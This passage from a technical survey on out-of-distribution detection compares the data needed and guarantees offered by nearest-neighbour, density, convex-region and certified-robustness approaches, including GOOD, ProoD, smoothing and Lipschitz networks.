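The amount of data depends on the size of the ID region. We can divide the region into N cells so small that no two points in a cell are more than r apart. One training input in a cell is enough for the detector to accept the whole cell. With n training inputs, the average probability that a new ID input falls into an empty cell is at most N/(2.718 × n). If every feature ranges from 0 to 1 and r is 0.1, this gives the following numbers:

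| Features | Cells | Training inputs that ensure 95% average recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 74 |
| 2 | 225 | 1,656 |
| 10 | about 10¹⁵ | about 8 × 10¹⁵ |

These numbers are enough for any P in that region, and a P concentrated in a few cells needs far less data. If the region's size has no known limit, no single n works for every P, but a developer can keep collecting data until recall is high enough.

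The developer could calibrate the nearest-neighbour threshold for 95% recall and compare it with r. If the threshold is no larger than r, the detector has both 95% recall and a β of 100%. But the developer cannot establish r from ID data alone, because those data do not show how close an OOD input might come. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that such a gap between ID and OOD inputs is plausible in the features of a suitably trained network. However, the classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, leaving practically no gap.

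#### Densities that change gradually

A gap is unnecessary if P and Q do not overlap and the density of Q cannot change abruptly. Formally, Q must have a Hölder continuous density, meaning that its density at two points x and y differs by at most C × ‖x − y‖^γ, where the developer knows C and γ. Since Q has zero density at every ID training input, its density nearby must be low.

Suppose there is one feature and both C and γ are 1. The density of Q is then at most 0.01 within 0.01 of a training input, and the interval within that distance contains at most 0.01% of OOD inputs. A detector that accepts such an interval around each of 50 training inputs accepts at most 0.5% of OOD inputs, so β is at least 99.5%. With more training inputs, the intervals must be narrower to keep the same guarantee.

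If P has the gradually changing density instead, the detector can estimate that density and accept only regions where it is clearly above zero. In both cases, the constants are assumptions about distributions the developer has not fully observed. A Q concentrated on a few exact images would violate the condition on Q.

#### A convex ID region

The earlier disc example showed that convexity is not enough when P has most of its probability on the edge. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that learning becomes possible if P also has a density, because the edge then has zero probability. The detector accepts the smallest convex region that contains the training inputs. If OOD inputs never occur inside the ID region, β is 100%, and recall approaches 100% as data accumulate.

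With one feature, the accepted region is the interval from the smallest training input to the largest. Given n training inputs, a new ID input falls inside it with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), so 39 training inputs give 95% average recall. With two or more features, no fixed number of inputs is enough for every distribution P, even if the region has a known maximum size.

This method works poorly on images. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, and the convex region around 1,000 such images has zero volume in that space. If P has a density, the detector therefore rejects practically every new ID image. The assumption is also doubtful for pixels, since it implies that a half-transparent overlay of two road signs is an ordinary road sign.

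### Certified detectors

An attacker may alter an OOD image slightly so that the detector accepts it. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) reports that, for a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure, changing each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 reduced the AUROC on CIFAR-100 images from 91.1% to at most 0.9%. A certified detector comes with a proof that no change up to a given size can lower an OOD input's score below a calculated value. The set of images that such changes can produce is called a ball around the input.

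Early work covered simple cases. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) guaranteed low confidence far from the training data and in balls around images of random noise. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) extended such guarantees to photographs of unfamiliar objects with a training method called GOOD.

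GOOD uses interval bound propagation, which calculates lower and upper bounds on the value of each part of the network over the whole ball. For example, if a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 0.49 and 0.51 and x₂ between 0.29 and 0.31, its output must lie between 0.67 and 0.73. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper bound on the classifier's confidence, and training lowers that bound on a large set of outlier photographs. For one picture of a chimpanzee, no change of up to 0.01 per pixel could raise a GOOD classifier's confidence in any of its ten classes to 22.7%.

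Researchers summarise many certificates with a guaranteed AUROC, which uses the worst possible score in the ball around each OOD image. GOOD's guaranteed AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 97.3% with house numbers as the ID data and changes of up to 0.03. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and changes of up to 0.01, it was only 42.3% for the version that Bitterwolf and colleagues considered the best compromise.

#### Certified β at 95% recall

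Meinke and colleagues separated the two tasks in their detector, ProoD. An ordinary network classifies the image, while a small certified network estimates the probability that the image is ID. With K classes, the final confidence is at most

(K − 1)/K × the highest ID probability in the ball + 1/K.

With ten classes, if the certified network's estimate cannot exceed 20% anywhere in the ball, the confidence cannot exceed 28%. The ordinary network can have any design, so ProoD kept 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87% for GOOD in the same tests.

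With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the guaranteed AUROC was 46.1% on CIFAR-100 and 53.3% on house numbers. At 95% recall, however, the certificates guarantee almost nothing. The table compares β on unaltered images with the β that the certificates guarantee for changes of up to 0.01. The last two rows use photographs of nine types of animal as ID data.

| Detector | OOD images | β, unaltered | β, certified |
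|---|---|---|---|
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | 52.0% | 0.1% |
| Certified network alone | CIFAR-100 | 16.1% | 12.5% |
| ProoD | House numbers | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Certified network alone | House numbers | 23.1% | 15.1% |
| ProoD | Flowers | 81.5% | 0.0% |
| Certified network alone | Flowers | 40.8% | 34.8% |

A threshold with 95% recall must accept ID images on which the classifier has fairly low confidence, and the certificates rarely prove that confidence on an altered OOD image stays below that level. The certified network alone keeps some of its guarantee, but it misses most OOD images, even unaltered ones. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no method available at the time could give useful bounds at this threshold.

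#### Smoothing and networks with a known sensitivity

In *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023) obtain certificates for a classifier of any design. They add random noise to the input many times and average the classifier's label probabilities. If the noise has standard deviation σ, moving the input by a distance d changes each averaged probability by at most 0.8 × d/σ. With σ = 0.25, if an OOD image has an averaged confidence of 40%, moving it by up to d = 0.1 cannot raise that confidence above 72%.

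That distance is very small for an image. Spread evenly over 3,072 pixel values, it changes each by about 0.002, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The guarantee also applies only to the averaged classifier. The developer has to estimate the average from a finite number of noisy copies, which takes a lot of computation, and the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

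Another approach is to build a network with a known Lipschitz constant L, so its score changes by at most L times the distance the input moves. If an OOD input x has a score s(x) above the rejection threshold τ, the detector also rejects every input closer to x than the certified radius, (s(x) − τ)/L. With a score of 0.9, a threshold of 0.5 and L = 1, this radius is 0.4. The review *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that most standard networks have a Lipschitz constant, but its value is unknown after ordinary training. The network therefore needs a design that fixes L and training that makes the certified radius large enough to be useful.

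*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses this kind of bound to reject every adversarial example altered by up to a set amount. This again causes false rejections of clean inputs. The guarantee covers small malicious changes, not unaltered objects of a new kind.

#### Inputs outside the certified balls

A certificate for one snow photograph covers only images almost identical to it. With a limit of 0.01, no pixel value may differ by more than about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. A second photograph of the same sign, taken a moment later, would probably exceed this limit. Certifying a million snow photographs therefore does not by itself guarantee that the detector rejects the next one.

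Larger changes can defeat a detector completely, as in Balachandran's test of WARDEN. Moving the features of OOD inputs a quarter of the way towards those of their nearest ID neighbours cut β by almost two thirds, to 21.6%.

Certificates are more useful when combined with labelled OOD data. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which is about certificates for classifiers, points out that only the original input has to be exchangeable with the calibration data, not the altered version. A developer could therefore calculate the lowest possible score in the ball around each labelled OOD input and calibrate the threshold on those scores. The detector would then reject at least 95% of new inputs from the same Q, on average over calibration sets, along with every altered version of those inputs within the ball. The threshold would be lower than one calibrated on the ordinary scores,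 so recall would fall, and there would still be no guarantee for a different Q.

### Assumptions and guarantees compared

| Route | What the developer needs | What it guarantees | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled mixed data | A clean ID sample, a mixed sample and an upper limit on the OOD share | A chosen β for the Q in the mixed sample, with chosen confidence | A limit below the true share, a new Q, or ID inputs that differ between the samples |
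| Calibration on labelled OOD data | At least 19 examples for a β of 95% | A chosen β for that Q, averaged over calibration sets | A new Q, or examples already used in training |
| Test of a fixed threshold | Independent labelled OOD examples | A lower bound on β for that threshold and Q, with chosen confidence | A new Q, or choosing among thresholds without a correction |
| Known distance between ID and OOD inputs | The minimum distance r | A β of 100%, with recall that grows with the data | An OOD input within r of an ID one |
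| Gradually changing density | No overlap, and known limits on how fast the density of P or Q changes | A β as close to 100% as the developer chooses, with recall that grows with the data | Overlap, or a density that changes faster than assumed |
| Convex ID region | A convex region without OOD inputs, and a P with a density | A β of 100%, with recall that grows with the data | Dents or holes in the ID region that contain OOD inputs |
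| Certificate for a ball | A given OOD input and a proven lower bound on nearby scores that exceeds the threshold | Rejection of every input in that ball | A larger change, or a different OOD input |
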